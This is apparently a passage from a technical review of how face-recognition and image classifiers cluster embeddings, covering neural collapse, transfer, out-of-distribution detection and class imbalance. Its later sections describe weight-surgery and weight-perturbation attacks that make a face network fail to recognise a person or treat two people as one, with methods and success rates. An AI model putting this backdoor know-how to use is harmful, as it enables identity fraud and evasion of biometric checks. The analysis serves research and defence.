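| SphereFace-R, ResNet-100 | 44° | 89.6° | 99.83% |
| FaceNet | 39° | 87.0° | 98.51% |

The average angle between photographs of different people is so close to 90 degrees that these networks can't be putting all faces in one narrow cone, so the small angles between photographs of the same person reflect real clustering. An average of 45 degrees between photographs of the same person corresponds to about 33 degrees from that person's centre. Calculating the angle from pairs of photographs in this way avoids the bias from small groups.

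FaceNet has the smallest same-person angle and the lowest accuracy. The networks differ in both training data and loss, so we can't tell why from the table. But errors come from the tails of the two distributions, such as a profile view or a pair of lookalikes, and an average is a poor guide to those cases.

Zehavi and colleagues also found that FaceNet's embeddings cluster by person one layer earlier, in the input to the final linear layer. The centre of each person's cone there corresponds to the centre of their cone in the output. Some of this follows from algebra, because a linear layer maps the average of its inputs to the average of its outputs. But the inputs didn't have to be clustered, since the final layer could have produced the clusters itself by discarding the directions in which one person's photographs differ. In FaceNet, the earlier layers do at least part of the clustering.

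### Structure inside and between the cones

Two photographs that are each 30 degrees from their centre are typically 41 degrees apart if they differ from the centre in random directions. Leroy and colleagues tested whether these directions are related to visible attributes such as hair colour, age or image contrast.

They used GAN-Control, an image generator with separate controls for head angle, age, hair colour, lighting and expression, to make more than 120,000 pictures of 40 synthetic people. They also altered brightness, hue and image quality directly, the last by blurring the picture or raising its contrast. A small change in one attribute, such as slightly lighter hair, moves the embedding a little. Leroy and colleagues recorded the direction of that movement, ignored its length, and compared it with the movement at nearby embeddings of the same person:

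energy = average of (1 − cosine between the two directions)

The energy is 0 if lightening the hair always moves neighbouring embeddings in the same direction, and about 1 if the directions are unrelated. Leroy and colleagues interpret a high energy as a sign that the network has learned to ignore the attribute, because the attribute's effect on the embeddings has become irregular.

The attributes' energies covered a wide range, whereas all of them would be near 1 if a cone were structureless noise. In FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace, contrast and lighting had the highest energies, while head angle and age had the lowest. So when a person turns their head, the embedding tends to move in a consistent direction within the cone. FaceNet had lower energy than the other two networks for every attribute, and AdaFace was slightly more sensitive than ArcFace to hair colour and hue.

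Leroy and colleagues then fine-tuned ArcFace and AdaFace on synthetic people who varied in only one attribute. For each attribute, the energy was highest after fine-tuning on that attribute, as expected if the measure tracks what a network has learned to ignore. The energy does not measure how far an embedding moves, so an attribute can have a consistent direction and still contribute little to the width of the cone.

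To study how the networks arrange different people, the researchers used real photographs of 1,965 celebrities, labeled for 40 attributes. They took at most one photograph per person for each value of an attribute, then compared the distances between people who share that value with the distances between people who differ. The two distributions were clearly different for most attributes. The effect was strongest for attributes that rarely change within one person, such as sex or baldness, and weak for those that change often, such as smiling. Across the attributes, variability within a person correlated negatively with the effect on distances, with coefficients from −0.57 to −0.66 in the five networks. Identities form separate clusters, but no attribute came close to doing so.

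Shared lasting attributes help explain why the nearest neighbours are closer than random. People who share them have cones that point in more similar directions, even though the average pair of cones is almost perpendicular.

Attribute directions inside a cone also violate the independence assumption, so the angles between pairs of photographs of the same person should vary more than the rule predicts.

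### Transformer-based face networks

Most of these measurements come from convolutional networks, but Öztürk and Marcel found the same pattern in a small vision transformer they trained with the CosFace loss. Its equal error rate on RFW fell from 34.1 per cent with 1,000 people in the training data to 3.1 per cent with the full training set, and the difference between known and unknown people also shrank.

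In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues looked for attribute directions in two convolutional networks and two transformers, ViT-Base and Swin-Tiny. They trained a sparse autoencoder on about 17 million face embeddings from each network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds each embedding from a few directions in a large dictionary, here about 32 out of 8,192. They then searched the dictionary for directions that match a description such as "bald".

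Adding the "bald" direction to an embedding and decoding the result into a picture made the face look balder in all four networks. On a scale where 1 is a change from certainly not bald to certainly bald, the gain was about 0.5 for ViT-Base and both convolutional networks but 0.28 for Swin-Tiny. An image-and-text model scored the pictures, so the result depends on that model and on the decoder. For one of the convolutional networks, a second decoder gave changes in the same direction for smiling, sunglasses, a gray beard and being overweight. One direction had a similar effect on many people's embeddings, so different people's cones seem to share some internal structure.

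Todorov and colleagues also report that these edits barely affect identity matching. They set a threshold that accepts 1 per cent of different-person pairs, then moved one embedding in each LFW pair along a dictionary direction, by a step as long as the embedding. The table gives the share of same-person pairs the networks rejected.

| Network | Before the edit | Average over all directions | Worst direction |
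|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, AdaFace | 0.33% | 0.43% | 0.67% |
| ResNet-100, ArcFace | 0.27% | 0.42% | 0.63% |
| ViT-Base, AdaFace | 0.23% | 0.41% | 0.73% |
| Swin-Tiny, CosFace | 0.20% | 0.41% | 0.67% |

This result is less surprising than it sounds. A step of that length at right angles to the embedding turns it by 45 degrees. If two photographs of one person started 45 degrees apart, they would end up about 60 degrees apart. If different people's embeddings pointed in random directions, a threshold that accepts 1 per cent of strangers would be near 84 degrees, so most same-person pairs would still match. Almost any direction unrelated to the person would pass this test, so the decoded pictures are better evidence that the directions mean something. The transformers' small lead before the edit is at most four same-person pairs.

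### Differences between photographs, people and groups

The width of a cone depends heavily on the conditions of the photographs. Öztürk and Marcel compared two sets of photographs of the same 500 people, one with only frontal views and one that included profiles. Including profiles lowered the average cosine between a person's photographs by 2.27 standard deviations. Poor image quality lowered it by 1.64. Deng and colleagues found the same pattern in the errors of a ResNet-100 trained with ArcFace on a larger collection. Its accuracy was 99.82 per cent on LFW, 95.45 per cent on a version with large age gaps and 92.08 per cent on a version with large differences in pose.

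The evidence on age is less consistent. In Öztürk and Marcel's data, the spread of ages across a person's photographs had almost no correlation with the average cosine between them. But their collection was built around wide age gaps, so the spread may have varied too little from person to person to detect an effect.

Racial groups differ little in cone width. In Öztürk and Marcel's networks, group membership accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in the average cosine. *DenseFace* (Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues, 2026) likewise found similar concentrations of photographs around each person's centre in all four groups it compared. But false-match rates differed between the groups. When each network used a single threshold, set so that 1 in 1,000 pairs of different Caucasian people matched by mistake, the rate on RFW for pairs of African, Asian or Indian people was 4.8 to 8.8 times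 as high across four networks.

Bultygov and colleagues attribute this to the spacing of the cones. For each face, they found the 128 nearest centres among 54,000 people, balanced by race and gender, and measured how densely those centres are packed. Nearly all the centres are close to perpendicular to one another, so the unadjusted measure gave almost the same density for everyone. Subtracting 60 degrees from each angle showed that non-Caucasian people and women have more crowded neighbourhoods.

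Adjusting the match scores for density, using 128 neighbours, reduced the false match rate for African pairs in one CosFace network from 8.82 times the Caucasian rate to 0.91 times. The result depends heavily on the number of neighbours, as the ratio was 0.15 with 32 and 4.89 with 1,024. The adjustment is therefore weaker support for the spacing explanation than the direct measurements, in which the groups had cones of similar width but different distances between neighbours.

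## Tests of what the geometry does for classification

In face verification, crowded cones raised false-match rates even when they were no wider than other cones. An ordinary classifier is less exposed to this problem because it compares an image's class scores with one another, not with a fixed threshold.

### When the linear layer picks the nearest centre

The squared distance from an embedding x to the centre of class k is

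|x − μ_k|² = |x|² − 2 μ_k · x + |μ_k|²

The squared distance from a feature vector x to the centre μ_k of class k is |x|² − 2μ_k · x + |μ_k|². The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest centre belongs to the class with the largest value of μ_k · x − |μ_k|²/2. A linear layer picks the class with the largest w_k · x + b_k. The two rules agree on every input if w_k = μ_k and b_k = −|μ_k|²/2. Multiplying all the layer's scores by the same positive number, or adding the same vector to every w_k, doesn't change which class it picks. If the centres all have the same length, the constants b_k are equal and can be left out. Neural collapse aligns the weight vectors with the centres in this way, which is why *MahaVar* (2026) describes the collapsed linear layer as equivalent to a nearest-mean rule.

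With unequal lengths and no constants, the rules can disagree. Suppose the centres are (3, 0) and (0, 1), the weight vectors equal the centres, and an embedding falls at (1, 1.5). The second centre is nearer both in squared distance (1.25 against 6.25) and in angle (34 degrees against 56). But the scores are 3 and 1.5, so the linear layer picks the first class, purely because that class has a longer weight vector. Adding the constants −4.5 and −0.5 changes the scores to −1.5 and 1, and the rules agree again.

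A classifier can be accurate without following the nearest-centre rule. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compares an ordinary VGG17 network with one designed to collapse, both trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The ordinary network scored 37.5 on a measure of disagreement with the rule, where zero is full agreement, and the other scored 0.3. Their error rates on the 100 classes were almost the same, at 12.2 and 12.6 per cent. The rule is more useful for a class that has no weight vector, such as a new person or a species with five photographs.

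### One threshold for everyone

A single verification threshold works only if same-person angles are smaller than different-person angles across the whole population. Separating each person from their own neighbours isn't enough.

The earlier algebra for two photographs of one person extends to photographs of two different people. If the photographs lie at angles t₁ and t₂ from centres that are φ apart, and deviate from those centres in independent directions, the cosine between them is about cos t₁ cos t₂ cos φ. Suppose A and B are lookalikes with 25-degree cones and centres 50 degrees apart, while C has a 50-degree cone whose centre is at right angles to everyone else's.

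| Pair of photographs | Typical angle |
|---|---|
| A and A | 35° |
| A and B | 58° |
| C and C | 66° |
| C and anyone else | 90° |

A threshold of 45 degrees separates A from B, and one of 78 degrees separates C from everyone else. No single threshold does both, because any threshold high enough to accept C's typical pairs would also match A with B.

Softmax training does little to prevent this. Adding 10 to all of an image's class scores leaves its loss unchanged, so the network can't learn a common cut-off from the loss. *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (2026) likewise notes that the loss doesn't constrain compactness and separation across the whole dataset. One answer is to set a separate threshold for each person. *A framework for improving the performance of verification algorithms* (2014) recommends this in principle, since the threshold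 needed for a given false-match rate depends on how common a person's looks are. But it also points out that each threshold must then be set from even less data.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold-Consistent Margin Loss for Open-World Deep Metric Learning*, measured the problem in image retrieval. For each test class, they scored a range of thresholds by combining the share of same-class pairs accepted with the share of different-class pairs rejected. Their inconsistency measure is the average squared gap between a class's score curve and the overall average. Higher accuracy went with more consistent thresholds among weaker networks, but with less consistent ones among the most accurate networks. This is only a correlation, as the networks differed in loss, architecture and batch size.

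They then changed the clustering directly by adding a loss term that pulls together same-class pairs whose cosine is below about 0.9 and pushes apart different-class pairs whose cosine is above about 0.5. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs split so that no test species appears in training, the term cut a ResNet-50's inconsistency by 61 per cent and raised the share of images whose nearest neighbour was the right species from 70.7 to 72.2 per cent. With ArcFace as the main loss, however, inconsistency fell by only about a sixth, and on photographs of cars one ResNet-50 improved by just 4 per cent. Because the term changes both the width of the class cones and the spacing between them, the experiment can't separate the two effects.

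### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A classifier assigns every image to one of its classes, even if the image shows something the classifier never learned. If images from the learned classes stay in narrow cones, an embedding far from every cone should be a sign that the image belongs to none of those classes.

This relies on unfamiliar images landing outside the cones, and they often don't. Training tends to make a network ignore differences that don't separate the known classes, and those may be the only differences that set an unfamiliar object apart. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a particularly severe loss of feature dimensions in networks trained on images from a single domain.

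The usual distance measure is the Mahalanobis distance, (x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (x − μ_k), which gives more weight to deviations from the class centre in directions where classes normally vary little. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that its performance differs widely between models and traced this to large variations in embedding length. Scaling the embeddings to length one consistently improved detection across 44 models. This result supports using directions, but it doesn't test whether tighter classes help, because they didn't change the networks.

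Harun and colleagues did vary the clustering. They added a block called a projector between the feature extractor (the encoder) and the classifier. They fixed the projector's weights in a simplex pattern to encourage collapse, and used an extra loss term to keep the encoder's embeddings spread out. They tested detection of unfamiliar images on eight other image collections, using a score computed from all the class scores together. Their detection error is the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones, so a detector that ignored the image would have an error of 95 per cent.

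| VGG17 features | Spread within classes | Detection error |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, kept loose | 2.175 | 87.6% |
| Ordinary network | 0.766 | 94.9% |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.0% |
| Fixed projector, two layers | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| Fixed projector, one layer | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| Fixed projector, wider | 0.320 | 69.7% |

Harun and colleagues conclude that stronger collapse improves detection, and fixing the projector's weights tightened the classes and lowered the error. But tighter classes don't always improve detection. The ordinary network is tighter than the loose encoder and detects no better than chance, and the two tightest versions do worse than the third tightest. A network's design evidently affects detection in ways that within-class spread doesn't measure. Even the best version accepts about two thirds of the unfamiliar images.

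Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reached the opposite conclusion by switching centre loss on and off in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The detector for unfamiliar images combined Mahalanobis distance, the largest cosine to a class and the uncertainty of the prediction. Its average probability of ranking a random familiar image above a random unfamiliar one was 0.9483 without centre loss and 0.9366 with it, although centre loss improved classification. The gap is small and comes from one dataset. The detector also beat an ensemble of five networks, which scored 0.8827, but Ray had given it an advantage by tuning it on house-number images from the same collection as one of the three tests.

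The two studies use different detectors, which may explain part of the conflict. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many detectors on convolutional networks and vision transformers. Detectors based on class centres or decision boundaries ranked higher when the features were more collapsed, while others did better on less collapsed features. The correlation between collapse and detector rankings was 0.37 to 0.70. The researchers also used eight collapse measures from VGG-13 networks to predict which detectors would suit a ResNet-18. The shortlists came 55 to 80 per cent closer to the best possible choice than the strongest single detector did. Collapse is therefore useful for choosing a detector, but the evidence is mainly correlational and doesn't show that tightening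 a network's classes would improve detection.

### What tight classes lose

Hui and colleagues give an example of how collapse can destroy information. Suppose a network learns to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five and maps each group to a single point. A later classifier that uses those embeddings can't tell the five kinds in a group apart, so it can't exceed 20 per cent accuracy on the original ten.

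They tested a milder version of this on digits and CIFAR-10. They trained networks to sort images into two broad groups, saved them at different stages of training, and then fine-tuned all the weights of each saved network on the finer classes. The more collapsed networks ended up less accurate, but they had also trained for longer, so the collapse may not have caused the lower accuracy.

*Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine objectives: softmax, label smoothing, dropout, extra weight decay on the last layer, a penalty on large scores, normalised scores, cosine softmax, a separate yes-or-no loss for each class, and squared error. They froze the networks and trained new linear classifiers on the embeddings for eight other image collections.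 To measure clustering, they divided the average cosine distance within classes by the average over all pairs and subtracted the result from 1, so a fully collapsed network scores 1.

Plain softmax had the loosest classes, at 0.35, and the lowest ImageNet accuracy, but its features transferred best on most of the collections. On a test of car models, its features reached 60.3 per cent, compared with 15.3 per cent for squared error, which had the tightest classes, at 0.85. Across the nine objectives, the rank correlation between tightness and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

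The nine objectives differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied a single setting, the temperature of cosine softmax. Temperature is the inverse of the scale factor s in the margin losses, so the temperatures in the table correspond to values from s = 100 down to s = 12.5.

| Temperature | Class separation | ImageNet accuracy | Car models | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.236 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 93.6% |
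| 0.03 | 0.475 | 77.5% | 51.8% | 87.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.634 | 77.6% | 38.6% | 78.3% |
| 0.08 | 0.770 | 77.6% | 25.7% | 63.2% |

From 0.05 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy doesn't change, but accuracy at identifying car models drops by a third. This is good evidence that the extra tightness discards detail that the new tasks need. An ImageNet class may cover many models of car, so the differences between them count as noise within the class.

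Tight clustering does little harm to transfer if the whole network can be retrained. After fine-tuning, networks first trained with softmax, cosine softmax or squared error all scored between 91.3 and 91.4 per cent on car models. Kornblith and colleagues explain that the loss mainly affects the last few layers, which fine-tuning changes anyway. Tight classes also helped when the new task shared many of its classes with the old one. Slightly tighter features did best on only one of the eight datasets, a collection of cat and dog breeds, and 25 of its 37 breeds are ImageNet classes.

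*A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) varied the spread of features through a weight in the loss and tested the features on object detection. The paper suggests that a moderate spread works best, but the best score, 53.27 at a weight of 0.2, was only slightly above the 53.21 at a weight of zero. The only clear difference was a drop to 51.47 at a weight of 0.8.

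### Replies in defence of collapse

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) argue in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* that collapse carries over to classes outside the training set and helps a network learn them from a few examples. Galanti (2022) proves in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* that when features collapse, the nearest-centre rule makes few errors on new classes, even with centres estimated from a handful of samples. The proof assumes that old and new classes come independently from the same distribution, and Kothapalli adds in a review that there must be many training classes with enough data in each.

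The assumption largely settles the conflict with Kornblith and colleagues. New people are the same kind of class as the people a face network trained on, so the network can still safely discard the differences it learned to discard. Car models are much finer classes than most ImageNet categories, so discarding the differences within ImageNet categories makes car models harder to classify.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* that the relation between collapse and transfer depends on which data the collapse is measured on. Networks whose embeddings were more collapsed on the new task's classes transferred better. On the original training data, less collapsed features went with better transfer, but only up to a point. An untrained network's features are also far from collapsed, but they are useless because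 its classes overlap.

These findings are correlational. The first is unsurprising, because features that already group the new classes make them easy to learn, but it has exceptions. When Li and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to the cat and dog breeds, full fine-tuning gave the tightest training clusters (a spread of 0.12) but only 86.3 per cent accuracy. Their own method, which adjusts about 7 per cent of the weights, gave a spread of 0.39 and 92.1 per cent accuracy.

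*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) proposes that when features are learned without labels, each class needs to be tight only along the directions that matter for the classification decision. The features could then keep other detail for later tasks.

### When rare classes merge

If some classes have far fewer training images than others, the weight vectors of the rare classes can become identical. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) calls this minority collapse. The network then gives all the rare classes the same probability whatever the input, so its choice among them is no better than chance.

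The weight vectors for the rare classes merge because common classes dominate the total loss. Keeping these vectors separate reduces the loss only slightly but still adds to the penalty on weights. Past a certain imbalance, the added penalty is larger than the reduction in loss.

*Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) gives an exact threshold at which rare classes merge in the model with free embeddings. They merge once the penalty strength exceeds √n/N, where n is the number of images in each rare class and N is the total number of images. With 10,000 images in total, the threshold is 0.001 for 100 images per rare class and 0.0001 for one. Experiments matched this formula. The theory was less accurate about when all classes collapse together. In one case, it predicted a threshold of 0.0102, while the experiments gave between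 0.0086 and 0.0094.

The weight decay penalty can matter as much as the class imbalance. *Imbalance Trouble* (2022) reports that with weight decay of about 0.0005, the rare classes merge only when the common classes are more than 1,000 times as large, and that with no penalty they never fully merge at any finite ratio. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) finds that even the common classes collapse to zero if the dataset is large enough relative to their size, and recommends a weaker penalty.

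Real networks show the effect under extreme imbalance. *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) used seven CIFAR-10 classes with 1,000 images each and three with one image each, and found the weight vectors of the three rare classes hardly distinguishable. Even at a less extreme ratio of 100, Sun and Shi found accuracy on the rare classes below chance. These experiments varied the class sizes directly, so they are good evidence that imbalance causes rare classes to merge.

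Contrastive training can have the same problem. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that for a common contrastive loss, the embeddings of all the rare classes merge at the optimum if one class makes up at least 92.92 per cent of the data and the others share the rest equally. This holds for any number of classes.

The thresholds above don't directly apply to face recognition models trained with margin losses, even though face collections have many people with few photographs each. Margin losses fix the lengths of the weight vectors, so training can't lower the loss by shrinking them. Neighbouring ArcFace centres are 66 degrees apart on average, so most have not merged, though a few pairs may have merged among the people with the fewest photographs.

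### Features that outlast the final layer

When a network learns classes in sequence, the training data becomes imbalanced because the old classes drop out. A common remedy is replay, which keeps some old examples and mixes them into later training. Lanzillotta and colleagues tested how much knowledge of the old classes remains in the embeddings and how much in the final layer. They measured the network's own accuracy on old classes, then froze its embeddings and trained a new linear classifier on the full old and new data.

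In one experiment, a ResNet with ten-dimensional embeddings learned CIFAR-100 in four groups of 25 classes, with 5 per cent of the old images kept for replay. On earlier classes, the network's own accuracy fell by 52 points and the new linear classifier's by 26. With a separate final layer for each group, the losses were 18 and 15 points. So the embeddings also lost information, but much less than the final layer did when all the classes shared it. In pretrained networks, Lanzillotta and colleagues found almost no loss in the embeddings.

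They attribute the gap partly to collapse. The few stored images of an old class shrink to a tight cluster, which is tighter when fewer images are stored. Many boundaries separate such clusters perfectly, but most of them cut through the class's other images, which are more spread out. The stored images' centres are also too far from the global mean.

To check this, they built a classifier from the true class centres and the true spread within classes, then replaced these with estimates from the stored images. Accuracy fell when they ignored the true spread, and fell further when they also used the stored images' centres. This supports the explanation, although the main experiments varied the number of stored images and changed the clustering only as a side effect. The surviving information is also hard to use, because the new linear classifier needed all the old images and replay is meant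 to avoid keeping them.

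## Weight-editing experiments that remove or merge cones

If the embeddings of each person's photographs cluster around one direction, deleting that direction from the embedding space should stop a face recognition network from recognising that person and leave everyone else almost unaffected. Zehavi and colleagues tested this on FaceNet. They call the edit weight surgery because it changes the last layer's weights linearly and needs no further training.

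The weight edit is designed as an attack that needs no trigger. One version hides a person by making the network fail to match photographs of them with one another. Another makes the network treat two people as one, so that either could travel on the other's passport. The attacker could then publish the edited model as a fine-tuned copy of the original.

The edit is also useful as an experiment because an edited FaceNet differs from the original by one known change to its geometry. Networks trained with different losses differ in many ways besides how tightly their classes cluster, so comparing them rarely isolates the effect of the clustering.

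### Removing one person's direction

Recall that an embedding at angle t from its person's centroid c is

x = cos t · c + sin t · u

where u is the photograph's own departure from the average. Deleting the direction c removes the first term and leaves sin t · u. Scaled back to length one, this is just u. The cosine between two photographs of the person, about cos² t before the edit, becomes u · v, where v is the second photograph's departure. If the two departures are independent, a pair that was 41 degrees apart ends up near 90 degrees, like a pair of strangers. Zehavi and colleagues call the result a shattered class.

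The result no longer depends on the angle t, so a person's photographs scatter as completely from a wide cone as from a narrow one. Successful scattering is therefore weak evidence that cones are narrow, and better evidence that a person's photographs share one direction and little else. Suppose someone's photographs instead formed two clusters, frontal views and profiles, with centres 60 degrees apart and each photograph 25 degrees from its own centre. Removing the overall average would leave the part that distinguishes the clusters, so two frontal views would end up only about 58 degrees apart, and many of those pairs might still match.

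Zehavi and colleagues illustrate the edit with their three-dimensional digit classifier. Removing one digit's direction flattens the space into a plane, where that digit's points surround the origin while the other nine digits stay clustered. This would work badly as an attack because all angles between the scattered points are equally likely in a plane, so a third of the pairs would still be within 60 degrees of each other.

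### What happens to everyone else

Let h be the component of a unit-length embedding along the removed direction. Suppose two embeddings have the same h. Both lose the same component, so the distance between them doesn't change, but each shrinks to length √(1 − h²). Scaling them back to length one stretches the distance. Since the squared distance between unit vectors is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them, the edit gives

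1 − cos θ (after) = [1 − cos θ (before)] / (1 − h²)

For a random direction in 512 dimensions, h² averages 1/512. The edit therefore multiplies 1 − cos θ by about 512/511, which widens a 41-degree angle by about 0.04 degrees.

Zehavi and colleagues apply this formula to any random pair, but it assumes equal values of h, which is more reasonable for two photographs of one person than for photographs of two different people. For different people, the two components are unrelated, and the cosine shifts by roughly 1/512 in either direction. This changes the angle by only about 0.1 degrees, so the conclusion still holds.

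The effect is much larger for someone whose centroid is close to the removed direction. The table shows the formula's results for photographs 30 degrees from their own centroid, so pairs start 41 degrees apart.

| Angle between a person's centroid and the removed direction | Angle between two of that person's photographs, after the edit |
|---|---|
| 90° | 41° |
| 75° | 43° |
| 60° | 46° |
| 45° | 53° |
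| 30° | 65° |
| 0° (the target) | 90° |

Even a fairly close lookalike, 60 degrees from the target, moves by only five degrees. The edit is selective because few people are closer to the target than that. In the digit classifier, h² averages one third, so if the features of two images of a typical other digit were 41 degrees apart, the edit would widen the angle to about 51 degrees.

A component shared by all embeddings would also reduce selectivity. Every centroid would contain it, so removing one centroid would remove part of the shared component from every embedding. FaceNet has little of this problem because its embeddings of different people are 87 degrees apart on average.

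### Merging two people

Zehavi and colleagues merge two people by removing the direction c₁ − c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the two people's centroids. Points that differ only along a removed direction become the same point, so the two centroids coincide. Photographs of the two people then share a centre and differ only in how each one deviates from it.

The merged cone is wider than either original. If the centroids are perpendicular, each is at 45 degrees to the removed direction and loses about 30 per cent of its length, while the photographs' departures from their centroids keep nearly all of theirs. Zehavi and colleagues treat every photograph as lying at 45 degrees to the removed direction, which gives h² = 1/2. If θ is the angle between two photographs, 1 − cos θ then doubles, so a pair 41 degrees apart ends up about 60 degrees apart.

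Doubling is exact only in the limit of very narrow cones. Photographs 30 degrees from their centroid have a smaller component along the removed direction, with h² of about 0.375, so the 53 degrees in the table is more accurate. Pairs with one photograph of each person start at 90 degrees and also end up at about 53.

A verification threshold that accepts ordinary pairs at 41 degrees may reject many pairs at 53 degrees. Zehavi and colleagues therefore also stretch the space along the merged centroid, which narrows the merged cone again. This distorts the space for other people too, so a stronger stretch merges more pairs but lowers ordinary accuracy further.

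### Results on FaceNet

Zehavi and colleagues edited their two FaceNet models, one trained on VGGFace2 and the other on CASIA-WebFace, and measured ordinary accuracy on LFW and SLLFW. They took the targets from Pins Face Recognition, a separate collection of celebrity photographs. For the tests with random targets, they excluded anyone who also appears in LFW.

Each setting had 100 attacks. Each attack used centroids computed from nine tenths of the target's photographs, and the edit was tested on every pair from the remaining tenth. The results therefore show that the held-out photographs share the direction found in the rest.

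| Weights and test set | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after scattering | Target pairs scattered | Accuracy after merging | Target pairs merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace, LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2, SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace, SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

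The largest loss of ordinary accuracy was 0.19 percentage points, or about 11 of the 6,000 pairs. With the CASIA-WebFace weights, accuracy on LFW rose slightly. Changes this small are expected for people whose centroids are nearly perpendicular to the removed direction.

Scattering worked on more than 97 per cent of pairs in every setting. If people commonly had two or more separate clusters, many more pairs would still have matched. But scattered photographs are still slightly more alike than photographs of strangers. With the VGGFace2 weights on LFW, 2.59 per cent of scattered pairs still matched, compared with at most 1.4 per cent of pairs of strangers, the rate if all of the edited network's 41 or so errors on LFW were false matches. The departures are therefore probably not fully independent, as expected if attributes such as head angle move embeddings in consistent directions.

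Merging is more sensitive to the threshold. Zehavi and colleagues attribute its lower success on SLLFW to the widening of the merged cone, which pushes more pairs past that test's stricter threshold. The accuracy figures support this. With the VGGFace2 weights on SLLFW, the clean network accepts at least 89.7 per cent of ordinary same-person pairs, even if all its errors are false rejections, while the edited network accepted only 77.48 per cent of merged pairs. The stricter threshold also rejects more pairs of every kind, so part of scattering's 99 per cent success on SLLFW would have happened without the edit.

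Zehavi and colleagues also tried four pairs of celebrities who look very different, such as Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson. They expected these pairs to be hard to merge, but the success rates were between 98.14 and 98.47 per cent, higher than for random pairs. The geometry gives no reason to expect such pairs to be harder, because nearly all pairs of centroids are close to perpendicular. It is less clear why they were easier, but they may have had tighter cones, for instance because FaceNet had trained on them. VGGFace2 also consists of celebrity photographs collected online, so some of the targets may have been in the training data. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of merging people new to the network than it appears.

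### Ten edits in one model

Several edits can coexist because each removes only one of 512 dimensions. For a random pair, removing ten directions raises 1 − cos θ by about 2%, which widens a 41-degree angle by less than half a degree.

Zehavi and colleagues scattered ten celebrities in one model, applying each edit independently. The success rate for each person was between 96.39 and 97.81 per cent, at most 1.01 points lower than when that person was the only target. Ordinary accuracy on LFW fell from 99.35 to 98.87 per cent. This drop of 0.48 points is larger than the sum of the drops from the same ten edits made separately, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.03 points each, or about 0.3 in total. One reason, according to the paper, is that removing several centroids also removes every combination of them. The edits can therefore affect a person who is far from each target but close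 to the space that the targets span.

Merging four pairs in one model gave success rates of 97.91 to 99.07 per cent and lowered accuracy to 98.98 per cent.

Accuracy falls much further with more edits. Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), in *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper on detecting weight surgery, found that merging 40 pairs in FaceNet reduced ordinary accuracy from 99.8 to 89.8 per cent. Scattering 40 people reduced it by about 3 points. Removing 40 random directions from 512 dimensions would widen a 41-degree angle between a pair by only about two degrees, so the ten-point drop suggests that the removed directions mattered more for recognising other people than random ones would. The stretch that accompanies merging may also explain part of the drop.

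### Random changes to the weights

Dumford and Scheirer (2018) had earlier attacked face recognition weights without using the cones. In *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, they tried to make a network accept an impostor as one particular enrolled person. They randomly changed a small share of the weights in one layer, tested each altered network on about 10,000 images, and kept the changes that worked best.

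Their network was a ResNet-50 trained on VGGFace2, with embeddings of 2,048 numbers. It compared each new photograph's embedding with the average embedding of 100 photographs of the claimed person. They tried 150 impostor-target pairs, with 300 to 400 altered networks for each. A couple of hundred of these tests took 12 to 18 hours.

An attack counted as successful if the network accepted the impostor at least 40 per cent of the time and its accuracy on everyone else stayed within 1.5 points of the original. Only 15 per cent of the pairs met this standard. Another 23 per cent reached false-acceptance rates between 15 and 40 per cent, and a few networks reached 75 per cent.

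Zehavi and colleagues put the average success of this attack at about 37 per cent, compared with 94.82 per cent for their own merging method. The 37 per cent appears to average only the runs in which the network accepted the impostor at least 15 per cent of the time, so the gap over all 150 pairs is probably wider. The two experiments also used different networks, and Dumford and Scheirer's had a clean accuracy of only 88.7 per cent. Still, one calculated change did better than hundreds of random ones. The random search had to find by trial and error a change that moved one person's embeddings towards another's, whereas merging calculates that direction from the centroids.

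### The same edit in other kinds of network

Zehavi and colleagues tested only one architecture. Research on class unlearning, which aims to make a trained classifier forget a class without retraining it from scratch, gives some evidence from other architectures.

In *POUR*, Le, Peng and colleagues (2025) remove the direction of a class weight vector from the embeddings. They prove that if the class directions form a simplex, the remaining ones form a smaller simplex after the edit. Every other direction has the same cosine with the removed one, so the edit shrinks them all equally and leaves them evenly spaced. With ten classes, removing one increases the angle between each pair of the other nine from 96.4 to 97.2 degrees.

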